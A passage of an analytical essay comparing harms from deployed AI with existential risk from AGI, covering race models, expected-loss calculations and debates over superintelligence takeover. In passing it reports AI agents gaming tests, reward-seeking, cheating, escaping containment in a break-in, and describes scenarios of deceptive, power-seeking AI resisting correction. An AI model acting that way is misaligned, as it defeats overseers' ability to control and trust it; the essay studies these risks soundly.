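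Famous people have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, had settled five prominent predictions by September, and only the one about the Olympiad came true. The other four all overestimated how fast AI would advance. They included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. However, five predictions chosen for their prominence are too few to measure anyone's accuracy.

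EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million settled questions on four platforms, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. These results cannot establish the accuracy of an extinction forecast, because human extinction has never occurred and no one would survive it to check the forecast.

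Company leaders also have money at stake, though it is unclear which way that biases them. Talk of extinction can make a product seem powerful and attract investors, but it can also invite regulation and frighten customers. Commercial interest probably has little effect on Saeri's results, because only nine of the experts said they worked for frontier AI companies. It also doesn't explain all the high individual estimates, since Bengio, a university professor who does not sell AI models, gave 20%, which is within Amodei's range.

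## What models of an AI race predict

Saeri and colleagues' experts expected safeguards to greatly reduce the risk from competitive dynamics. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers one explanation. A developer that skips a month of safety testing gets the whole benefit of finishing a month sooner, but shares the harm from any catastrophe with its rivals and everyone else. Its rivals then have a reason to skip a month too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares the result to a patent race and warns that companies could cut safety until even the winner gained almost nothing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that racing also leaves less time and labour for AI safety research. Competition could therefore make AGI more dangerous than it would otherwise be.

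### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. If µ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

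A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two developers, A and B, that µ and *e* are both 1, and that neither developer knows its own capability or the other's. Each then wants only the best chance of winning with an AI that works.

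| A's safety | B's safety | A wins, AI works | B wins, AI works | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 54% | 32% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 32% | 42% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 24% | 30% | 46% |

If both are completely safe, each succeeds half the time. If A cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of finishing first rises to 68% and its chance of success to 54% (0.68 × 0.8). B can then recover some of its loss by cutting its safety to 0.7. The cuts continue until both developers reach 0.5, a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own safety alone. Both would prefer the first row, because at 0.5 each has half the chance of success it had there, and a disaster happens half the time. But if A alone goes back up to 0.6, its chance of success falls slightly and B gets most of the benefit.

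When no team knows any capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), or 1 if that is smaller. More teams and more hostility therefore both increase the danger. What the teams know also matters. With µ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capabilities | Each knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
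| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Knowledge about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when cutting safety is worth the risk. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the danger in one case, when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut safety.

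The most alarming rows assume that losing is as bad as a disaster. At *e* = 0.5, losing is halfway between success and disaster, and two teams that know nothing about capabilities take every precaution. A company director who thinks a disaster might kill their own family would presumably set *e* even lower, but a government that expects a rival state to use AGI to conquer it might set *e* close to 1.

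### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but makes a catastrophe less likely. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that companies see enormous value in being first and that AGI might cause a catastrophe that would hurt every company, no matter which one built the AGI.

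The main result is that dividing the same total resources among more companies shifts spending from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Above a critical number of companies, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Three companies compete for a prize worth 60, and each would lose 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 40% if all three race and 35% if one drops out. Even a company that knew it would win would expect 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −4. A company with a one-in-three chance of winning expects 0.6 × 20 − 40 = −28. But if it drops out while the others continue, it expects −35, so it stays in, even though all three would be better off if nobody raced.

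This could explain why some company leaders warn about AGI while spending billions to build it. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News that companies may support regulation because common rules would relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals. If so, their calls for regulation may be sincere as well as self-interested.

In the model, competition does not always reduce safety. Giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. Below the critical number of companies, it also makes AGI safer, because companies can put more into both speed and safety. A company that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too, and so can a cautious public project.

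The effect of the number of competitors is less certain than the headline result suggests. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which two competitors can be the worst case and adding more makes them less reckless. Each player decides how tightly to restrict its AI, and the least restricted AI determines the chance of catastrophe. With more players, loosening the restrictions a little is less likely to change who wins. The advantage from doing so is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², where *N* is the number of players. This fraction falls from 0.25 with two players to 0.16 with five. A merger that reduced three companies to two could therefore make the race safer in the 2026 model but more dangerous in the 2025 one.

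Polborn also found that all players end up equally reckless and that the one who most values winning determines how much restraint they can sustain. This is worrying because estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. A single developer that thinks the danger is negligible could lead all the others to abandon their caution.

### When rivals would hold back

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* argues that this is wrong if the shared danger is large enough. Suppose a superintelligence would cause doom with probability *p*, and that doom is *k* times as bad as winning is good. If the other side pauses, a developer that builds anyway can expect (1 − *p*) − *kp*, compared with zero if it pauses too. Pausing is therefore better whenever

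*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

The threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to do whatever the other does, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. An agreement to pause would still need verification, but neither side would want to break it while it trusted the other to comply.

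The value of *k* depends on who is deciding. One reader of the essay commented that someone who expects superintelligence to save them from ageing might value winning much more than a government would. The calculation also assumes that nothing bad happens during a pause, so a leader who feared that a third party would build the system would need a higher *p*.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed as they watch each other. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and there is danger only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of it. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disasters occur if the firms race:

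- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, and racing is an equilibrium.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one example between these cutoffs, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race gets about 1.5% less than if it kept racing. That loss is enough to stop it from slowing down, even though both firms would gain if they slowed down together. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs and makes pacing easier to sustain. But the firms consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would reject.

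Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge increases the danger, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and cannot react later. Developers of frontier models can react, so Fudenberg and Koh's result probably applies better to them. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face mostly involved an unreleased model, the kind of progress that rivals find hard to see.

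### The value of being first

Some models, such as the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), assume that the first developer to reach AGI takes everything. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, doubts this. In Sweet (2026), *Who'll win AI race?*, he says the race has no finish line and that most users will increasingly manage with a model well short of the best. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use Claude while another uses ChatGPT, and switching is fairly easy. Rivals also learn from and copy each other's advances. Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not be good enough.

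His argument is persuasive about today's chatbots, but AGI could behave differently. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, simulated competition between two economies. In some simulations the follower copied the leader's technology and caught up. Economists often assume that knowledge from research loses about 15% of its value a year, and at that rate half of a lead disappears in a little over four years. In other simulations the lead grew, because better AI was used more widely, which produced data and income that paid for still better AI. Recursive self-improvement could also make the lead grow, but it was not necessary. Sytsma had to guess the strength of several of these effects, so the simulations show that lasting dominance is possible but not how likely it is. Sytsma also assumed that AGI stays under control.

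National leads are even harder to define. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes one country with the best model and another that uses AI in more factories and hospitals. A lead matters militarily only if it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, and some leads disappear with the next model release.

Developers may race hard even for a modest advantage. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three laboratories in which a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of winning the main commercial prize against any one rival by about 2.5. A laboratory a year ahead of two level rivals would win only 55% of the time. Under Gan's other assumptions, this still produces a reckless race with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Making the head start half as decisive lowers that chance to 49%. Companies that wrongly expect the winner to take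 most of the market will still race for it. Furman says AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect if they hoped to win most of the market.

### The cost of safety

All these models assume that a developer must give up some speed or power for safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always make AI less safe, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A programming agent that alters its tests instead of fixing the code is a worse product as well as a misaligned one. Correcting such faults can attract customers, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that it may take few resources.

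Other precautions clearly take time. A company that holds back a finished model for outside testing loses sales and may lose its lead. Few customers can tell whether it tested for deception or properly isolated its most dangerous experiments, so it gets little commercial reward for either. The assumption therefore fits best where faults are rare or hard to see, as are most of the failures that might lead to loss of control.

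Even compulsory safety research can lose some of its effect if laboratories respond by expanding their capabilities research. In Gan's model, laboratories initially use 5% of their computing power for safety research and 50% for capabilities. If a rule raises the safety share to 25%, they take computing power away from customers and raise the capabilities share to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would have fallen further if they had kept the capabilities share at 50%.

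Slowing down helps in Gan's model because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. If they learned nothing, a delay would only make people live with dangerous systems for longer. Racing laboratories would then not choose to slow down, and a common rule would not require it.

### Copying and the race to the top

Another assumption of the models is that developers respond to one another. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested this with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also earned more immediately but increased the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

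In the researchers' fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe move raised the odds that a player would make one in the next round by about 80%. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the findings need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The setbacks affected only the player who took the risks, so the game cannot show how people would behave if a mistake could kill everyone.

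Companies that copy one another's recklessness might also copy caution. Anthropic hoped for such a "race to the top" when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The policy set out the safeguards Anthropic would need before training or releasing more dangerous models. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Imitation may not be the only reason, since several of them promised governments at a May 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish such a framework.

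In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities got too far ahead of its safety measures. One executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thinks being honest about such limits is better than keeping a promise the company would not follow, but worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

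This history supports a limited version of the race to the top. Companies copied a document that was easy to publish, but the company that started the trend would not keep a promise that might have made it lose its lead. Gan's model may help explain why copying is unreliable. When one of three evenly matched laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would be worth without it, but speed up if the prize is smaller.

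### From a model to a forecast

Gan's model gives the most striking numbers. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. To accept another month's delay, a racing laboratory requires it to reduce the total hazard by

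*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

In the formula, *N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits (0.25%). κ is the value of a month's lead in the contest (7.5%), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). For three laboratories, the formula gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under the common rule, the requirement is only *r*, or 0.25%, because no laboratory can gain on the others and the requirement reflects the danger to all of them.

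However, the 75% and the 18 months are inputs that Gan took from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan then chose κ so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were below about 12%, no value of κ would make them race that fast. The model can therefore show only how much difference competition would make if AGI were dangerous and real companies were racing this recklessly, but it cannot confirm either assumption.

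The other models also do not estimate the probability of catastrophe from evidence about real AI systems, so they cannot establish that AGI is a greater risk than current generative AI. They do give a reason to expect that AGI development would be more dangerous without regulation, especially where safety is costly and hard for outsiders to see.

Competition can also make current products less safe, for example by pushing a company to release a companion app before testing it on teenagers. But a company that harms its users can lose customers or face lawsuits, as Character.AI did. These pressures do less to prevent fraud, because victims seldom know which model the criminals used. They would do even less to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to sue.

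## Arguments about how to weigh the two risks

Even if racing makes AGI more dangerous, governments still have to weigh a possible catastrophe against the harm that deployed models already do. The usual method is to compare expected losses. Because extinction would kill everyone, even a small chance of it can outweigh a large amount of harm from current models each year. Critics dispute the probabilities and the assumption that people could not intervene in time, and some deny that the two risks are separate.

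### Probability times loss

Comparing fraud with extinction requires a common unit. The Forecasting Research Institute equates one death with $2.2 million of damage. At that rate, if deployed models did $100 billion of harm a year worldwide, the harm would be equivalent to about 45,000 deaths a year. The $100 billion figure is invented, but it is more than 100 times the AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded in 2025, which leaves plenty of room for unreported fraud and losses in other countries.

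About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If *p* is the probability that AGI causes extinction within *T* years, the two expected losses are equal when

*p* = 45,000 × *T* / 8.2 billion.

Over ten years, the break-even probability is 0.0055%, or one in 18,000. If the true probability is higher, AGI is the greater risk in expectation. The result depends on the yearly toll, the period and the weight given to people not yet born, who would number 100 trillion if 100 million were born every year for a million years.

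| Yearly harm from deployed models | Period | Weight of each future person | Break-even chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 year | None | 1 in 180,000 |
| $100 billion | 10 years | None | 1 in 18,000 |
| $100 billion | To 2100 | None | 1 in 2,400 (0.04%) |
| $1 trillion | To 2100 | None | 1 in 240 (0.41%) |
| $1 trillion | To 2100 | One-thousandth of a living person | 1 in 3,200 (0.03%) |
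| $1 trillion | To 2100 | Same as a living person | 1 in 3 million |

A longer period raises the break-even probability because the harm from current models keeps adding up, but forecasters' estimates of the chance of catastrophe also rise with the period. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, which is about nine times the break-even probability if current models do $100 billion of harm a year, and slightly below it if they do $1 trillion. The subject experts in the same tournament put the chance at 3%. At that estimate, current models would have to do more than $7 trillion of harm a year to be the greater risk.

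Money is a poor measure of some present harms, such as sexual images of children or the surveillance of dissidents. Someone who thinks these matter far more than fraud can use a higher figure for present harm, but it would have to be very high to change the ranking for anyone who puts the chance of extinction at several per cent.

The break-even probability also changes if one compares how much harm the same money could prevent in each case. Suppose a programme could prevent 20% of present harm, while the same money spent on AGI safety would lower the probability of extinction by only a hundredth of its value. The ten-year break-even probability then rises twentyfold, to 0.11%. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommends giving most time and energy to urgent risks while still taking the existential risk seriously, which makes sense if present harms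 are easier to reduce.

### Tiny and invented probabilities

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, compares this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs everything else. The essay suggests that anyone who accepted the AI version should want to stop all AI research immediately, and perhaps even bomb data centres. It also points out that governments spend little on deflecting asteroids, although a large one could wipe out humanity.

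The calculation above counts only people now alive, so it involves no infinite values. The probabilities in dispute are also not tiny, since several researchers at leading laboratories put the risk above 10%. The asteroid comparison supports taking AI more seriously. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from asteroids and comets and one in ten from AI. Low spending on asteroid risk therefore doesn't justify neglecting the risk from AI.

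Pascal's problem arises again if future generations count as much as people alive today. In the last row of the table, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction outweighs $1 trillion of harm every year until 2100, but no forecaster can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. The case for worrying about AGI is therefore more robust when it counts only harm to people alive today.

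The complaint that the risk estimates are invented is harder to answer. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are almost useless for policy, and that estimates should start from humanity's historical extinction rate, which is zero. That record is poor evidence about AGI, which nobody has built, though it is good evidence about volcanoes and asteroids, which people have survived for hundreds of thousands of years.

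*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, and that the possible harm is great enough that ignoring expert warnings would be foolish even if they are probably unfounded. This is a reason to take the warnings seriously, but it does not establish how much a government should give up to reduce the risk. However, a government that ignores AGI because the risk is unquantifiable is in effect guessing that the probability is below the break-even figure.

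### The case that superintelligence would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a probability near the top of the range in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments soon respond aggressively. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) divides the book's argument into four claims that must all be true for it to hold: present methods can produce superintelligence, it would be misaligned, it would overpower people, and nobody would get a second chance.

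MIRI argues that superintelligence is within reach, citing how quickly AI has passed human ability at particular tasks. In three days, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can enlarge a system by buying more chips. Barrett and colleagues accept that capability has grown with data and computing power, but question whether the trend will continue to superintelligence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic have made MIRI's claim more plausible since the book appeared.

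The argument for misalignment starts from the fact that developers cannot read a model's aims from the billions of numbers they adjust in training. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) explains the book's analogy with evolution. Early humans who enjoyed sweet food were more likely to survive because sugar provides energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and has no nutritional value. A model trained to win people's approval might similarly acquire an aim that coincided with winning approval in training but led to very different results once the model had more power.

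Most aims would also bring such a system into conflict with people. A system is less likely to achieve its aim if someone switches it off or changes the aim, and more likely to achieve it with extra money, computers and influence. It could therefore resist correction and seek power even without a survival instinct. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence.

Evidence from 2026 supports both sides. The reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues found in o3 resembles the predicted gap between what developers want and what training produces, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept pursuing tasks that seemed impossible. But Chen and colleagues' automated researchers reduced all ten of the faults they worked on. Barrett and colleagues say that some of the experiments in which systems learned the wrong goal used narrow agents, and that researchers dispute whether the results apply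 to language models.

MIRI argues that a misaligned superintelligence would win against humanity. It compares the superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI acknowledges that physical experiments would slow them down, but expects a superintelligence to run faster tests using tiny machines or engineered microbes. The superintelligence might then kill people without hating them, much as people destroy orangutans' forests because they want the land.

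Some optimists reply that a superintelligence would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them, because the economic principle of comparative advantage implies that even someone who is better at everything can benefit from trade. MIRI answers that this fails when the stronger side gains more by taking the weaker side's resources, just as people did not keep trading with horses after they had cars.

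The last claim is that developers could not learn from failure. A superintelligence that expected resistance would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so good behaviour in tests would prove little. After an extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Current models have not hidden their misbehaviour that carefully, since OpenAI's agents discussed their cheating in writing. MIRI anticipated such cases, arguing that the first systems to deceive people will do it badly and that observers will wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless.

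That answer may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, because both good behaviour and clumsy misbehaviour would fit it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that the book contains little evidence for its conclusion. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have a commercial interest in the question. A reviewer in Lawfare, who has no such interest, also considers the thesis unproven. The review leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in taking over, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

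The conclusion can be no more probable than all four claims being true together. For it to reach 90%, the claims must average about 97% each, given the ones before them. If each is 80% likely, the conclusion comes to 41%, and if each is 50% likely, it comes to 6%. A reader can therefore reject the book's near-certainty and still accept a risk far above the break-even figures that count only living people. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by a critic who agrees with about half of the book, similarly finds that the book proves less than it states.

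In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue for an international treaty that bans the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues observe that this proposal also depends on the claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that countries need it now, and that the book argues much less fully for these two claims. The book's argument also covers only present training methods, so it would not apply to a safer method.

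### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because a new method has no large effect until companies turn it into products and people reorganise their work around them. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity. Electricity took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, since factories first had to change their layouts. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A tool that the health software company Epic sold for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

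Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely. They disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They think people can stop a capable system from acquiring too much of it. Engineers already limit what software can reach, monitor it for unusual behaviour and install circuit breakers that halt it automatically. None of these methods requires the system to share human values. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who use AI themselves.

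They made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, but only barely, because the professionals' narrow lead in Wilson's comparison could easily have been due to chance. The persuasion prediction is harder to judge because experiments usually measure changes of opinion that require no sacrifice from participants.

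The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that a technology can differ from earlier ones even if its effects are gradual at first. Steam engines and power stations did not help design their successors, whereas METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent speedup at Anthropic.

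The Hugging Face break-in weakens both sides' arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor expected risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, but most of the attack came from an unreleased model. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not protect against a system that escapes from its developer. However, standard precautions of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend might have prevented the break-in.

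In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan clarified the limits of their reassurance. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* concedes that attackers need not wait for organisations to adopt AI, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They consider this more reliable than restricting access to powerful models, because openly available models are at most a few months behind the best. Resilience is a good response to harms that a society can survive and learn from, but it would help less against the kind of opponent Yudkowsky and Soares expect, which could defeat every defence at once.

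Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities. But expected loss depends heavily on the worst outcomes. If AI has a 95% chance of being a normal technology and a 5% chance of killing everyone, their description of the median is right, and AGI is still by far the greater risk in expectation. To reverse that ranking, they would have to show that catastrophe is very unlikely, not just less likely than a slower and safer future.

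### Points at which people could intervene

Richards and colleagues argue that extinction is very unlikely, because a hostile superintelligence would need things that only people can provide. They say that species have wiped out others by competing for the same resources, hunting them or changing their environment. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It could kill on a huge scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to build weapons that AI could control. The researchers argue that people would have a chance to stop at each step towards full automation or AI-controlled weapons.

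Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish between chances to intervene before and after superintelligence exists. They find the later chances unconvincing because a superintelligence could break into military networks, earn money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos.

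This reply is partly circular, because it assumes the superintelligence has whatever skills an escape requires. But some of the steps need only modest ability. The AI Frontiers summary mentions a language model with an account on the social network X that asked for money to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from donations. An AI with money could pay people to do physical work instead of waiting for robots, but it would need enough of them to keep working for it, and they might stop if they discovered its aims.

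Swoboda and colleagues think the decision whether to build superintelligence at all is a more promising point to intervene. Intervening there works only if people recognise a dangerous system in advance and everyone able to build one agrees not to. The events of 2026 make both conditions look doubtful. OpenAI missed the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause because its rivals might carry on. More hopefully, OpenAI could still shut the agents down once it understood what was happening, so there was at least one later chance to intervene with a system of that ability.

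That chance may depend on one company having the only copy. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) warns that if developers release AGI openly, or thieves steal it, users will remove its safeguards. Removing them from Meta's Llama 2 model cost about $200 in server fees. Nobody could switch off every copy of a released or stolen AGI. Kapoor and Narayanan also think powerful models will spread, but conclude that society should prepare for them. The AI Frontiers essay argues instead that nobody should build AGI until people can definitely control it.

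Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related argument, that human frailty causes the danger. Its premises are that AI threatens humanity only if people are careless, greedy, malicious or badly informed, that reducing those failings would therefore reduce the existential risk, and that society has good reasons to reduce them anyway. Its conclusion is that there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence.

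The Hugging Face incident shows this argument's appeal and its main weakness. OpenAI's poor containment and its failure to share information internally were familiar human mistakes, but general advice to be careful would not have revealed why the agents cooperated in an attack. Swoboda and colleagues similarly reply that reducing the relevant failings may require research on extreme scenarios. They add that if every mistake by a developer counts as human frailty, the argument's first step is true of any technology and is uninformative about AI.

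### Harms that accumulate

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk: Decisive and Accumulative*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh challenges the assumption, shared by the arguments so far, that present harm and existential risk are separate. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. In an accumulative risk, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption weaken institutions and reinforce one another until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

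A small effect of this kind could matter more than the direct harm. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a severe shock, such as a major war or pandemic. Suppose also that civilisation has a 0.1% chance of never recovering from such a shock, and that harm from AI raises this to 1%. The added existential risk is then 0.01 × 0.009, or 0.009% a year. If permanent collapse is as bad as extinction, this added risk is 16 times as bad as the $100 billion of yearly harm in the earlier example. The numbers are invented, but they show that someone who cares mainly about existential risk could still have a strong reason to reduce fraud and surveillance.

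There is little evidence that individual AI harms combine to make a society unable to recover. The surveillance platform in Mali and the growth of AI-generated abuse material are serious harms, but they don't demonstrate this cumulative effect. Countries have rebuilt after world wars, and people adapt to new kinds of fraud. The effect is also hard to disprove, since each year without a collapse could be another year of hidden decline. Researchers could test parts of the idea by measuring whether places with more AI-driven fraud or propaganda cope worse with later emergencies.

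Accumulative risk can also come from AGI. In the scenario in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity*, AGI takes over more jobs, more of the news and more management decisions without any sudden attack, and by the time the public wants to reverse course, no human institution has the power to do it. Barrett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares's case leaves out catastrophes caused by human malice and weakened institutions, involving AI short of superintelligence. If Kasirzadeh is right, current models contribute to existential risk, but unregulated AGI development could add to both sudden and accumulative risk.

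### Growth against extinction

A fair comparison should also count what people would lose by stopping. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones models a society that can use advanced AI for as long as it likes. While it does, consumption grows at rate *g*, and there is a constant yearly risk of extinction, δ. After *T* years, expected wellbeing is

e^(−δ*T*) × *u*(*c*e^(*gT*)),

where *c* is today's consumption and *u* converts consumption into wellbeing. The first part is the chance that everyone is still alive, and the second is how well off they are. Society should stop when another year of growth is no longer worth another year of risk, which happens when

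value of a year of life / a year's consumption = *g*/δ.

Jones takes the value of a year of life in the United States today to be about 6 times a year's consumption. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, the ratio of growth to risk is 10, so society should use AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption. At the same growth rate, society should never start using AI if the yearly risk is above 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

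How long it should continue depends on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When θ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. When θ is 2 or 3, wellbeing approaches a ceiling as income rises, so people who are already rich have little to gain by risking their lives. The table's last column applies the same assumptions to a single gamble that either makes everyone ten times richer or kills them all.

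| Risk aversion, θ | Years of AI use | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction | Highest acceptable risk for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 28% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 4% | 13% |
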